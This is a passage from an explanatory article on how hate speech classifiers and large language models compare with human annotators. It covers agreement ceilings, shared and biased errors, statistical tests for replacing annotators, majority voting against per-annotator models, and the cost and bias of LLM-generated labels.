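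A deliberate trade-off is probably part of the reason. During training, the team penalized mistakes on rare classes more heavily than mistakes on common ones. Compared with the 2022 English model, F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.39 for inappropriate comments and fell from 0.89 to 0.86 for acceptable ones. Overall accuracy falls because most comments are acceptable, but a moderation team might still prefer the new model.

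The paper also says that the multilingual model consistently surpassed the single-language ones, but the reported scores show a clear advantage only when the average includes languages that the older models weren't trained on, such as Italian comments fed to the English model. On its own language, each 2022 model did about as well as the multilingual one. The F1 scores, averaged over the four classes and weighted by how common each class is, were 0.83 against 0.81 for English, 0.83 against 0.82 for Italian and 0.78 against 0.79 for Slovenian. The multilingual model's main advantage is that it can replace three separate models.

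The network did not need disputed labels to match the annotators overall. The version trained only on agreed posts was the best of the three on English and close to the annotators in every language. But it did worse than the first version on inappropriate posts in all three languages, with an F1 of 0.30 against 0.39 on English. More than half of the inappropriate labels were on disputed posts, so discarding those posts removed much of what the network could learn about the class. The comparison is not quite even because, as Grigor and colleagues point out, the first version saw two copies of each agreed post in every pass and so had more training.

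Small differences between these models deserve little weight. The Slovenian model's F1 for offensive tweets was 0.69 in the 2022 papers but 0.65 when Grigor and colleagues scored it for their own comparison.

### Later reports of parity

In more recent work, researchers score both the annotators and the classifier against a third set of labels, instead of using the annotators as the reference. Umansky, Kubli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving hate speech detection with large language models*, did this with 494 German-language comments from the websites of two Swiss newspapers, including comments that moderators had hidden or deleted. Three experts from the research team labelled the comments independently, with an alpha of 0.73, then discussed the disputed ones until they agreed on the final labels, which served as the reference.

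Five groups, 204 people in all, labelled the same comments: trained research assistants, activists from a women's rights organisation, volunteers in a citizen science project and paid workers from two online platforms. Each group labelled a comment by majority vote among three of its members. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, on 100 or 250 comments with one group's labels. By comparison, IMSyPP had used at least 50,000 posts per language.

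On the simpler task of separating harmful comments from harmless ones, the research assistants had an F1 of 0.84 and the best fine-tuned model had 0.83. When the task also required separating hate speech against a group from other toxic comments, both had 0.71. Without fine-tuning, the model had 0.79 on the simpler task and 0.65 on the harder one. On the simpler task, the model without fine-tuning found 226 of the 238 harmful comments, but 106 of the 332 comments it flagged were harmless. Fine-tuning helped mainly by reducing these false alarms.

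This is a strong result for so few training labels, especially since the model matched the majority verdict of three trained people, which is usually more reliable than one person's. But the test was small. If a classifier correctly finds 200 harmful comments, six more errors would lower its F1 from 0.84 to 0.83. Nearly half the test comments were harmful, a far higher share than on an ordinary platform, so the model would not have the same precision there.

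The study also shows how much parity depends on who the annotators are. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini matched or beat the other four groups on F1. Alpha on the simpler task was 0.51 among the research assistants but 0.08, close to chance, among the workers from Appen, one of the paid platforms. A developer who compared a classifier with the Appen workers could truthfully report that it beat human annotators, but the result would tell us very little. IMSyPP's annotators agreed with each other far more often than the Appen workers did, so matching them was harder.

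The largest margin by which a classifier beat human annotators in these reports is also the one with the least evidence. *HUME* (2025) compares people with text embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that a simple classifier can use. On a toxicity task, the best model labelled 86.7% of the texts correctly and the human annotators 73.3%. But there were only two annotators and 45 texts, so the gap is six texts. The annotators agreed with each other on 35 of the 45.

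Modern language models also don't always match human annotators when simply prompted to classify text. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, gave three small models a short instruction, with no definition of hate speech and no training on labels. On three datasets, the kappa between one human annotator and the consensus of the other two averaged between 0.47 and 0.84. The best model reached only 0.22 to 0.30 against the same kind of consensus.

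## Does matching the annotators mean that a classifier can replace them?

A classifier at parity with its annotators may still have room to improve, and it may also be a poor substitute for them. Kralj Novak and colleagues argue that annotator agreement "poses intrinsic limits to the performance achievable" by a model, and that a model which has reached it "can not be drastically improved". Many machine learning researchers hold the same view, but it is wrong as a strict rule.

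### Is annotator agreement a ceiling?

In the simplest case, every post is either hateful or not, each annotator labels 90% of posts correctly, and the annotators' mistakes are unrelated. Two annotators then give the same label if both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree on 82% of posts. A perfect model agrees with an annotator whenever that annotator is right, which is 90% of the time. The ceiling for a model's agreement with an annotator is therefore eight percentage points above the annotators' agreement with each other.

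If each annotator is right on 90% of posts and errors are independent, a model that is right on a share *q* of posts agrees with each annotator on 0.1 + 0.8*q* of them. Agreement of 82% therefore means that *q* is 0.9, so the model is as good as one annotator. That is a modest standard, because at least two out of three annotators are right on 97.2% of posts (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If a project that takes the majority of three people replaces them with a model as accurate as one annotator, its errors rise from 28 to 100 in every 1,000 posts.

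A classifier can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, even if there is no right answer. Suppose 70% of annotators would call the Harbour Party comment offensive and 30% would not. Two annotators picked at random agree on it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that labels it "offensive" agrees with 70% of them. No label matches more annotators than the most popular one, so a model that always gives the most popular label will agree with annotators at least as often as they agree with each other, whether they disagree through carelessness or conviction.

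Predicting the majority label gives the best accuracy but not always the best F1 score for a rare class. If 40% of annotators would call each post in a set violent, two annotators compared with each other have an F1 of 0.40 on those posts. A model that follows the majority flags none of them, so its F1 is 0. A model that flags them all has an F1 of 0.57, but its label differs from most annotators' labels on every post. The best label for such a post therefore depends on which score the developer wants to raise.

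Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the ceiling claim with simulations. Two artificial annotators labelled items with some randomness, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels, half from each. All three then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the annotators' average F1 with each other was 0.58, and the model's average F1 with the annotators was 0.67.

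The researchers then complicated the simulation by giving the annotators different thresholds, making them more or less consistent, hiding from the model a variable that the annotators used, and adding noise to the model's answers in half the runs. The model still came out ahead in 46 of 54 combinations. Different thresholds increased its lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. In all eight combinations where it lost, it lacked a variable that the annotators could see.

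Real systems have also scored above the supposed ceiling of annotator agreement. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 of these systems, described in six papers, for tasks such as identifying terms in clinical notes. Richie and colleagues suspect that people still believe in the ceiling partly because low agreement does tend to go with poor model performance. The correlation was 0.48 in their simplest simulation. Agreement is therefore useful for predicting performance, but a team that mistakes it for a limit may stop improving its classifier too early.

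Hate speech models have mostly matched human annotators but have not clearly surpassed them. Missing information, such as the conversation around a comment, may be one reason.

### Shared errors

The figure of 97.2% depends on the annotators making unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that all of them make the same mistake on 5% of posts, perhaps because a phrase from an unfamiliar dialect sounds like a threat. On the other 95%, each annotator errs independently one time in twenty. Each is still right about 90% of the time, but the other figures change:

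| | Unrelated errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator is right | 90% | 90% |
| Two annotators agree | 82% | 91% |
| A majority of three is right | 97% | 94% |
| A perfect model agrees with an annotator | 90% | 90% |

When annotators share errors, a perfect model falls slightly short of parity. A model that makes only the shared mistake agrees with each annotator on 95% of posts, so any comparison with these annotators would rank it above the perfect model. Adding annotators who make the same mistake would not help, because their majority can never be right on more than 95% of posts.

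Even if a classifier makes no more errors than a person, its errors are less varied than a team's. If one of ten annotators always excuses insults to politicians, the habit affects a tenth of the labels, and a second reader will often catch it. A classifier with the same habit applies it to every post on the platform, and a majority vote over three runs gives the same answer as one run. If a harmless joke about tipping people into the harbour goes viral, a team of reviewers will probably remove some copies and leave others, while the classifier will remove all or none of them.

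Prejudice is a plausible source of shared errors. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, looked for it in annotators and then in a classifier. They asked 857 American adults to rate typical members of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants, women and liberals, for warmth and competence on an eight-point scale. The participants then labelled 56 posts about these groups from the social network Gab. For each extra point of competence they gave a group, participants assigned 3% more hate labels to posts about it, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants were about 25% lower. Warmth had no significant effect.

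The effect on the number of hate labels is small, and the annotators were novices working from a one-sentence definition. The researchers also studied trained annotators, using 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 research assistants. They had no stereotype ratings from the assistants, so they estimated stereotypes from how closely group names were associated with words for warmth and competence in English Wikipedia. The assistants disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent.

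Finally, the team trained a BERT classifier on 80% of the same posts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The classifier made more false alarms and missed more hate speech in posts about the groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. Its false alarm rate was 100% for posts that mentioned "bisexual" and 3% for posts that mentioned "Buddhist". Some terms appeared in only a few posts, so the most extreme rates are unreliable.

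These results are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues counted an error whenever the classifier departed from the annotators' majority label, so if most annotators shared a prejudice and the classifier reproduced it, that counted as correct. They found that the classifier does worse on groups about which its annotators disagree. Inconsistent training labels could explain this without any stereotype passing from annotators to the model, and so could BERT's pretraining text. The classifier was also poor overall, with an average F1 of 0.48. Still, whatever the cause, a classifier whose errors fall mainly on posts about particular groups is a worse replacement for annotators than its overall score indicates.

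### Noise or difference of opinion?

Self-agreement helps to separate momentary noise, such as a tired annotator misreading a tweet, from lasting differences of view. If all disagreement were noise, annotators would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. But when IMSyPP's Slovenian annotators labelled tweets as acceptable or unacceptable, they repeated their own label on 90% of tweets and matched a colleague's on 81%.

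*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to turn such figures into an estimate. Its central idea is the primary label, the one an annotator would give most often if they could judge the same post many times without remembering their earlier answers. Suppose an annotator departs from the primary label with probability *f* on each reading. With two classes, two readings differ when exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-disagreement is:

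*r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) ÷ 2

For the Slovenian tweets, *r* is 0.10 and *f* is about 0.05. Two annotators with identical primary labels would therefore disagree on 10% of tweets through noise alone. The real annotators disagreed on 19%, which implies that their primary labels differed on about 11% of tweets. By this estimate, about half of the disagreement is stable.

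The estimate is rough. It assumes that noise is equally likely on every tweet, although annotators probably waver more on borderline ones. Annotators who remember their first labels will look more consistent than they are. A stable difference between annotators may also come from a misunderstanding of the guidelines.

The same figures give a better idea of the highest agreement a classifier could reach. If the stable differences between annotators are spread thinly over many tweets, the best possible classifier would match an individual annotator's label on about 89% of tweets. If they are concentrated on tweets that split annotators evenly, it would match about 85%. IMSyPP's Slovenian model matched 81% on this two-way choice. Kralj Novak and colleagues are therefore wrong that annotator agreement is the limit, but probably right that no drastic improvement is possible on this measure.

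Gordon and colleagues use primary labels to correct a classifier's test score. Their question is what share of people would agree with each of its decisions. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate *f* from posts that the same person labelled twice. Few datasets have many repeat labels for any one post, so the researchers group posts by how much annotators disagreed on them and estimate *f* for each group.
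2. Adjust each post's label shares to remove the noise. With two classes, the adjusted share is (observed share − *f*) ÷ (1 − 2*f*), or 0 if that is negative. If 60% of annotators call a comment toxic and *f* is 0.176, the adjusted share is about 65%.
3. Draw at least ten labels per post at random from the adjusted shares to make a new test set.
4. Score the classifier against these labels with any of the usual measures.

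They applied this to 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, with four to ten annotators per comment and about 100,000 repeat labels. They also scored an imaginary "oracle" that always returns the majority label. In an ordinary test the oracle is perfect by definition. After the correction, its precision was 0.77 and its recall 0.49. About a quarter of the judgements on comments the oracle flagged were "not toxic", and about half of all "toxic" judgements were on comments it did not flag.

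Gordon and colleagues measured both the oracle and a real classifier by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The real classifier's score fell from 0.97 in the ordinary test to 0.73 after the correction, the same as the oracle's corrected score. By this standard the classifier had almost no room to improve, yet many people would still have disagreed with its decisions. On a less contested task, choosing the intended meaning of a word in a sentence, the oracle's corrected accuracy was 99.7%.

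The corrected scores may be too low. The researchers checked the method on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled three or more times, which gave a good idea of their primary labels. The correction closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy between ordinary labels and these better ones. The correction also treats every primary label as equally valid. That suits a study of public opinion better than a platform's written policy, because an annotator who consistently misapplies the policy lowers the classifier's score as much as one with a reasonable objection.

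### Tests for replacing an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that, unlike an accuracy score or the deconvolution, gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a classifier can replace annotators. They designed it for large language models, but it works for any classifier. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 posts.

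The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that person with the model. For each post, it calculates the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model and the share who gave the same label as the person left out. The model's advantage probability is the proportion of posts on which its share is at least as high as that person's. The annotator's advantage probability is calculated the same way, so ties count for both.

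Suppose the model and an annotator called Ana tie on 80 of 100 posts, the model wins 8 and Ana wins 12. Ties count for both, so the model's advantage probability is 0.88 and Ana's is 0.92. Because a model is much cheaper than a person, the test subtracts an allowance from Ana's figure. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test then checks whether the model's figure is significantly higher than Ana's reduced one. If Ana is a skilled annotator, the model passes the test (0.88 against 0.77). If she is a crowd worker, the margin (0.88 against 0.82) is too small to be significant.

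The procedure is the same for each of the other annotators, with a correction for running several tests at once. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. Passing does not show that the model is as good as they are. In the example, it was slightly worse than Ana, and the allowance for cost made up the difference. Researchers choose that allowance themselves, so readers need to know its size to interpret a result.

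Rare classes are a more serious problem for hate speech. If an annotator calls 1% of posts violent, a program that never answers "violent" differs from that annotator on only that 1%. Its advantage probability can be at most 0.01 lower than the annotator's, far less than any of the suggested allowances, so it would easily pass on 1,000 random posts. Calderon and colleagues saw something similar in ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their sources, where 89% of the human scores were the top mark. The only model to pass was a weak one that also gave the top mark nearly every time. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the posts to compensate for lopsided labels, and anyone testing a hate speech classifier should do so.

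Weak annotators, like the Appen workers, also make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues tell researchers to report how much the annotators agree and to use a smaller allowance when agreement is low.

A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems. It repeatedly draws a random sample of posts and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. It compares Krippendorff's alpha for the human and mixed panels, and the model passes if there is strong evidence that the mixed panel's disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, is less than 10% higher than the human panel's. Different people can label different posts, which suits large projects where each annotator sees only part of the data. But every post needs at least three human labels, and IMSyPP has only two.

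Because alpha corrects for chance, the program that never answers "violent" would fail the test. If three annotators each call 1% of posts violent and have an alpha of 0.50 between them, replacing one of them with the program lowers alpha to about 0.25, and the test would allow a loss of only 0.05. Even capable models often fail. Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset.

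Both tests measure how well a model reproduces what the annotators have in common, so neither can detect an error that the annotators share. They can also hide a minority's view. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always returns the majority label scores best on the basic version of their test. They acknowledge that in hate speech detection a single sensitive annotator, often from an underrepresented group, may be the one who recognises the offence, and they suggest a variant that gives minority votes more weight. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately within each group of annotators.

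### Majority vote or a model of each annotator?

Majority voting makes sense when annotators are usually right and their errors are mostly noise. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently, their majority label is right 97.2% of the time. A majority label also suits prescriptive guidelines and moderation decisions, since a platform must either remove a post or leave it up.

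The same arithmetic works against a minority that is right. Suppose a post contains a coded insult that only 20% of annotators recognise. One annotator flags it 20% of the time, a majority of three 10% and a majority of five 6%, so adding annotators makes the result worse. This problem is most likely when the insult targets a small group, whose members would recognise it but seldom make up most of a panel.

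Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined what majority voting discards in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts. In 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, the workers were split only between hate speech and offensive. Posts with a majority label of offensive were disputed most often (68%), followed by hate speech (51%) and normal (36%).

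The researchers attribute disputes over whether a post was hate speech or offensive to different thresholds for where hate begins. The words that crowd workers marked to justify their labels provide some evidence for this. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two people had marked substantially overlapping words, and some had marked exactly the same ones. These people judged the severity of the same passage differently. But disputes between hate speech and offensive made up less than half of the disputed posts (42.6%). In the other 545, at least one person saw nothing wrong, which is arguably a deeper disagreement.

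Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three BERT classifiers. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from the share of annotators who chose each class, so a post with two votes for hate speech and one for offensive counted as two thirds hate speech and one third offensive. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to classify a post.

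| | Majority labels | Label shares | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hate speech against offensive | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The classifier trained on majority labels was 22 points less accurate on disputed posts, and neither alternative narrowed the gap. Much of this drop is unavoidable. When three annotators split two to one, each has only a two-in-three chance of being in the majority, even with their own vote included. An accuracy of 58% is not far below that. On such posts, accuracy mainly measures how well a classifier predicts which opinion happened to win among three particular people.

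The comparison is also unfair to the classifier with one output per annotator. Averaging the outputs merges the separate opinions again, as the researchers acknowledge, and the scoring uses majority labels, so even perfectly learned minority opinions would not improve the score. The classifier's one clear advantage was that it was less confident about its mistakes. A platform could use that lower confidence to send contested posts to human reviewers and automate decisions only on posts where people are likely to agree.

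*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) gives another argument for keeping individual labels, citing studies in which models that captured disagreement performed better and estimated their own uncertainty more accurately. Muhumuza and colleagues cite Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), who found that predicting how members of the targeted group would rate a post recovers information that a majority vote loses. Muhumuza and colleagues also point to jury learning, a 2022 method that models every annotator and lets the operator decide how much weight each demographic group receives. The operator must then say openly whose judgement counts, whereas under majority voting the recruitment of annotators settles this implicitly.

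These methods need more information about each annotator. Jury learning needs demographic information, which HateXplain does not have, and a model of an individual needs many labels from that person. A project with a fixed budget must choose between more labels per post and more posts, and Kralj Novak and colleagues consider the right balance an open question.

Annotation is also hard on people recruited from the targeted groups, because they have to spend hours reading abuse aimed at people like themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting them only with proper pay, content warnings, mental health support and the freedom to decline.

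## Can large language models supply the labels instead of people?

In hate speech detection, a large language model can label training data for a smaller classifier, judge live posts itself, or supply the reference labels used to test other classifiers. GPT-5.1 judged posts directly in the 2026 Twitter audit, and judging posts this way requires accuracy on ordinary traffic, where hate is rare. Random mistakes in training labels often do little harm, but mistakes in reference labels are harder to notice because they change the score of every classifier tested against them.

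### Training labels: German TikTok comments

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared people and models as sources of training labels. They collected comments under the TikTok videos of six German political parties and kept 277,902 after removing duplicates, emoji-only comments and comments in other languages. The language model Llama 3.3 picked out 25,974 that concerned immigration. The task was to find comments hostile to immigrants, as opposed to critical of immigration policy.

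Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these comments. Three or six workers labelled each of 1,200 comments, and the majority labels became the reference. The other 3,800 got one label each and became training data. Agreement between the workers, measured by alpha, was 0.49 in a pilot round and 0.43 in the main round. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3.5, also labelled the whole pool.

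The researchers compared seven ways of obtaining training labels. Either people or a model labelled all 3,800 training comments, up to 530 of them chosen at random, or up to 530 chosen by active learning, in which the classifier itself picks the comments that would teach it most. In the seventh condition, a model labelled all 24,774 comments outside the reference set. The team then fine-tuned four pretrained networks of the BERT type (encoders) on each set of labels, ten times each from different random starting points, or seeds. These are the average macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to the F1 of both classes:

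| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| Whole pool from GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| Whole pool from Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

Classifiers trained on 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels did about as well as those trained on 3,800 crowd labels, except ModernGBERT, which did better with GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2's advantage came mostly from labelling more comments. When it labelled the whole pool, three of the four networks did better than with human labels, and german-bert did worse. Qwen3.5's labels worked as well as the crowd workers' only when it labelled the whole pool. Active learning did not reliably beat random selection with either kind of label, perhaps because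 the Llama filter had already removed the irrelevant comments.

The gain is real but small, about 0.02 on average. The ten seeds show how much a score depends on the random start of training, but not on the choice of test comments. After the researchers set aside some reference comments for tuning, 1,020 were left for testing, and only about 220 of those were anti-immigrant, so the lead could easily be smaller on another sample.

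### What the labels cost

GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, and the Llama filter cost another $6. Human labels for 5,000 comments cost $416. Hakimi and colleagues assign $316 of that to the 3,800 training comments and conclude that the model's labels cost about a tenth as much.

That overstates the cost of the human training labels, because it divides the bill by the number of comments, although three to six people read each reference comment. In the main round, six people were each paid for three hours and gave 6,650 labels in total. At that rate, 3,800 labels cost about $165. The model's labels for the whole pool cost about a sixth as much, and were still far cheaper per label.

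Three hours' pay for about 1,100 labels also works out at ten seconds per label, compared with 36 seconds in IMSyPP, so a slower and better-paid project might have produced stronger training data. But the same six people supplied both the human training labels and the reference labels, which should have favoured the classifiers trained on human labels.

Qwen3.5 ran on the researchers' own hardware. Renting the same machines would have cost about $73, or about $7 with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. Reasoning had no consistent effect on the resulting classifiers.

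### One question or two?

In an early pilot, ten crowd workers answered a single question: is this comment anti-immigrant? Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.175. The researchers then split the question in two:

1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively, for instance through hostility, stereotypes or blame for social problems?

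A comment is anti-immigrant only if both answers are yes. "The asylum office takes far too long to decide" gets one yes and one no, but someone answering a single question may label it anti-immigrant because of its topic and angry tone.

The models had the same difficulty. On the 5,000 comments that people had also labelled, the results were:

| Source of labels | Comments labelled anti-immigrant | Agreement with human labels |
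|---|---|---|
| People | 22.8% | |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 28.1% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 37.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 40.0% | 76.0% |

A program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the human labels on 77.2% of these comments, more often than GPT-5.2 did when asked one question. Both models flagged more comments than people did, even when asked two questions. People confirmed only 61% of the comments GPT-5.2 flagged when asked two questions and 49% of those it flagged when asked one.

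The two-question wording helped most when there were few labels. With 3,800 training labels, it raised macro-F1 over the one-question version by 0.018 to 0.050 on every network. With the whole pool, the two versions scored within 0.021 of each other, and the one-question version was ahead on german-bert.

The one-question prompt also had a looser definition, which counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, while the second of the two questions is only about how the comment portrays people. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer definition rather than from splitting the question.

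Other studies also find that labels change with the prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies and found that the choice of model and prompt could lead researchers to wrong conclusions. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, gave three small open models 500 tweets, 43% of which were hateful according to human labels. Mistral labelled between 65% and 75% of the tweets hateful, depending on which of four reasonable prompts it was given. With the plainest prompt, Zephyr labelled exactly 43% hateful, but it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones. These errors cancelled out because the tweets were split fairly evenly, so a researcher who checked only the total would not have noticed them.

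### Each model has its own errors

In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on human labels made an average of 2.1 false alarms for every hostile comment they missed. The ratio was the same with GPT-5.2's two-question labels, but 3.2 with Qwen3.5's.

The models' results also varied by topic. On comments about welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2 flagged 29 percentage points more than people did with one question, but only 1 point more with two. Qwen3.5 flagged 16 points more even with two questions. On comments about border control, every version of both models flagged at least 45 points more than people did. There were few such comments, and people disagreed about many of them, so the gap had little effect on the overall scores.

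Human annotators also differ in how often they flag comments. One of the six flagged 65% of the welfare comments, while the others flagged between 18% and 33%, but that person labelled only some of the comments.

Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With human labels, 2% to 14% of a classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.90, depending on the network. The range was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. If a moderation team sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers, the reviewers will see a smaller share of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on model labels.

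All these results depend on the crowd's majority label being a sensible reference. To check this, an independent expert labelled 120 of the 1,200 reference comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73), with 96% agreement on comments the crowd had labelled unanimously and 72% on the rest. The expert's average kappa with individual crowd workers was 0.65, compared with 0.47 between the workers themselves. This is good evidence that the workers' errors were partly random and that a majority vote removed some of them.

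The expert agreed with Qwen3.5 on only 75.8% of the same comments. In 26 of the 29 disagreements, Qwen3.5 had flagged a comment that the expert considered acceptable. According to the expert's notes, the model often treated vague comments as being about immigrants, or restrictive opinions on policy as hostility.

### Bangla and older models

In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful. Three graduate students had labeled each comment as sexual harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful.

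The prompt assigned the model an identity, such as a female annotator or a politician, and the researchers measured how often the label changed with the identity. With Qwen 2.5, a small model, the label changed for 0.86% of comments between the female and not female identities. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it changed for 31.45% between journalist and not a journalist. An annotator's profession should not affect a label under written guidelines, so the second figure indicates that GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels are very unstable.

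Accuracy was often poor too. GPT-4o Mini had an F1 of 0.42 and a kappa of 0.42 when it labelled in the role of a politician. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. Hasan and colleagues placed none of the 17 models in their "human-like" category.

The standard for that category is very high. For full marks on classification, a model needed an F1 and a kappa of at least 0.85, far above the agreement of about 0.6 that IMSyPP's trained annotators reached with each other. The classes also overlap, since many comments are both harmful and offensive. The models scored better with fewer classes, and removing "offensive" helped most. All the models, including the strongest, such as OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old by the standards of late 2026. The study is good evidence against using these models for fine-grained Bangla labels, but weak evidence about current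 ones.

Hasan and colleagues also asked the models to justify their labels. Most of the justifications closely resembled the ones people had written, even when the label was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their similarity measures tend to give high scores to almost any fluent text, but a convincing explanation is still not a reliable sign of a correct label.

### Target groups, dialects and politics

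More recent models still differ from people in systematic ways. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested nine of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on an English collection in which 11,143 people had answered ten questions about social media comments. The questions range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. A statistical model separates four influences on each answer:

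log odds of answer *k* over answer *k* − 1 = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is how extreme the question is, α is the rater's reluctance to give hateful ratings and τₖ is the threshold for answer *k*. Because the model estimates α separately, it can compare raters who read different comments.

All nine language models were less reluctant than the median person to rate comments as hateful. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more reluctant (correlation 0.52), which brought them closer to people. Reversing the order of the questions made most models more reluctant, but the effect was statistically significant only for the four least capable of the nine.

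Compared with their own general tendency, the models applied the overall "hate speech" label more readily than people did, but answered yes less readily to the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. All nine models also had a lower threshold for hate against Muslims than their general tendency would predict, and most had a higher one for hate against gay people. A classifier trained on such labels would probably protect some groups better than others.

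Research from 2019, reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found that classifiers trained on human labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Using a model's labels instead does not necessarily help. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) trained classifiers on labels from GPT-4 and Llama 3 for seven datasets and tested them on tweets in African American and Standard American English. They found that training on these labels can lead to racial bias.

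Most research on political bias involves telling the model to adopt a political persona. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), the small model Llama 3.1 8B flagged more posts with a left-wing persona than with a right-wing one, whichever side the posts attacked. Two larger models were more sensitive to attacks on the persona's own side. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) found in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* that such personas influenced ordinary models less than "uncensored" versions with little safety training. The ordinary models were also more accurate, at 69.0% against 64.1%.

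These experiments show that a prompt can push a model's labels towards one side, but they don't measure how biased the labels are without a persona. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that personas had a modest effect on hate speech detection compared with model size and target group. For a labelling project, the choice of model and its accuracy on each target group therefore seem to deserve more attention than its political leanings.

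### Models as the reference

HateBench, a benchmark published in 2025, tests hate speech detectors on texts written by language models. Becker, Jongen and colleagues rebuilt it with newer models in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (2026). They could not label the 16,524 new texts by hand, so they used GPT-5 mini, after first testing it against the human labels in the original benchmark.

The judge matched 86.4% of the human labels. It labelled 748 texts hateful that people had considered harmless, and 270 harmless that people had considered hateful. Its F1 for hate was 0.96 on texts about Christians but 0.75 on texts about Asian people and 0.76 on texts about Black people. On 900 of the new texts, it matched 87.6% of the researchers' own labels, and it again labelled harmless texts hateful more often than the reverse, by 58 to 19. The texts are not social media posts, so the exact rates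 may not apply to such posts.

The judge's accuracy on the original benchmark was 0.866, the same as that of TweetHate, one of the best detectors in the original study. That makes it hard to interpret any score based on the judge's labels. Suppose that the judge and a detector are each wrong on 13.4% of texts:

| Errors of judge and detector | Detector's measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| On entirely different texts | 73.2% |
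| Unrelated | 76.8% |
| On exactly the same texts | 100% |

Scored against the judge's labels, a perfect detector would get 86.6%, and a detector that copied all of the judge's mistakes would score 13 points higher. Testing models on labels made by models is circular because detectors score higher the more they resemble the judge, and a system built on a similar model or trained on the judge's labels will resemble it more than others do. Two of the detectors in the HateBench study were OpenAI products, like the judge, so they may share its errors.

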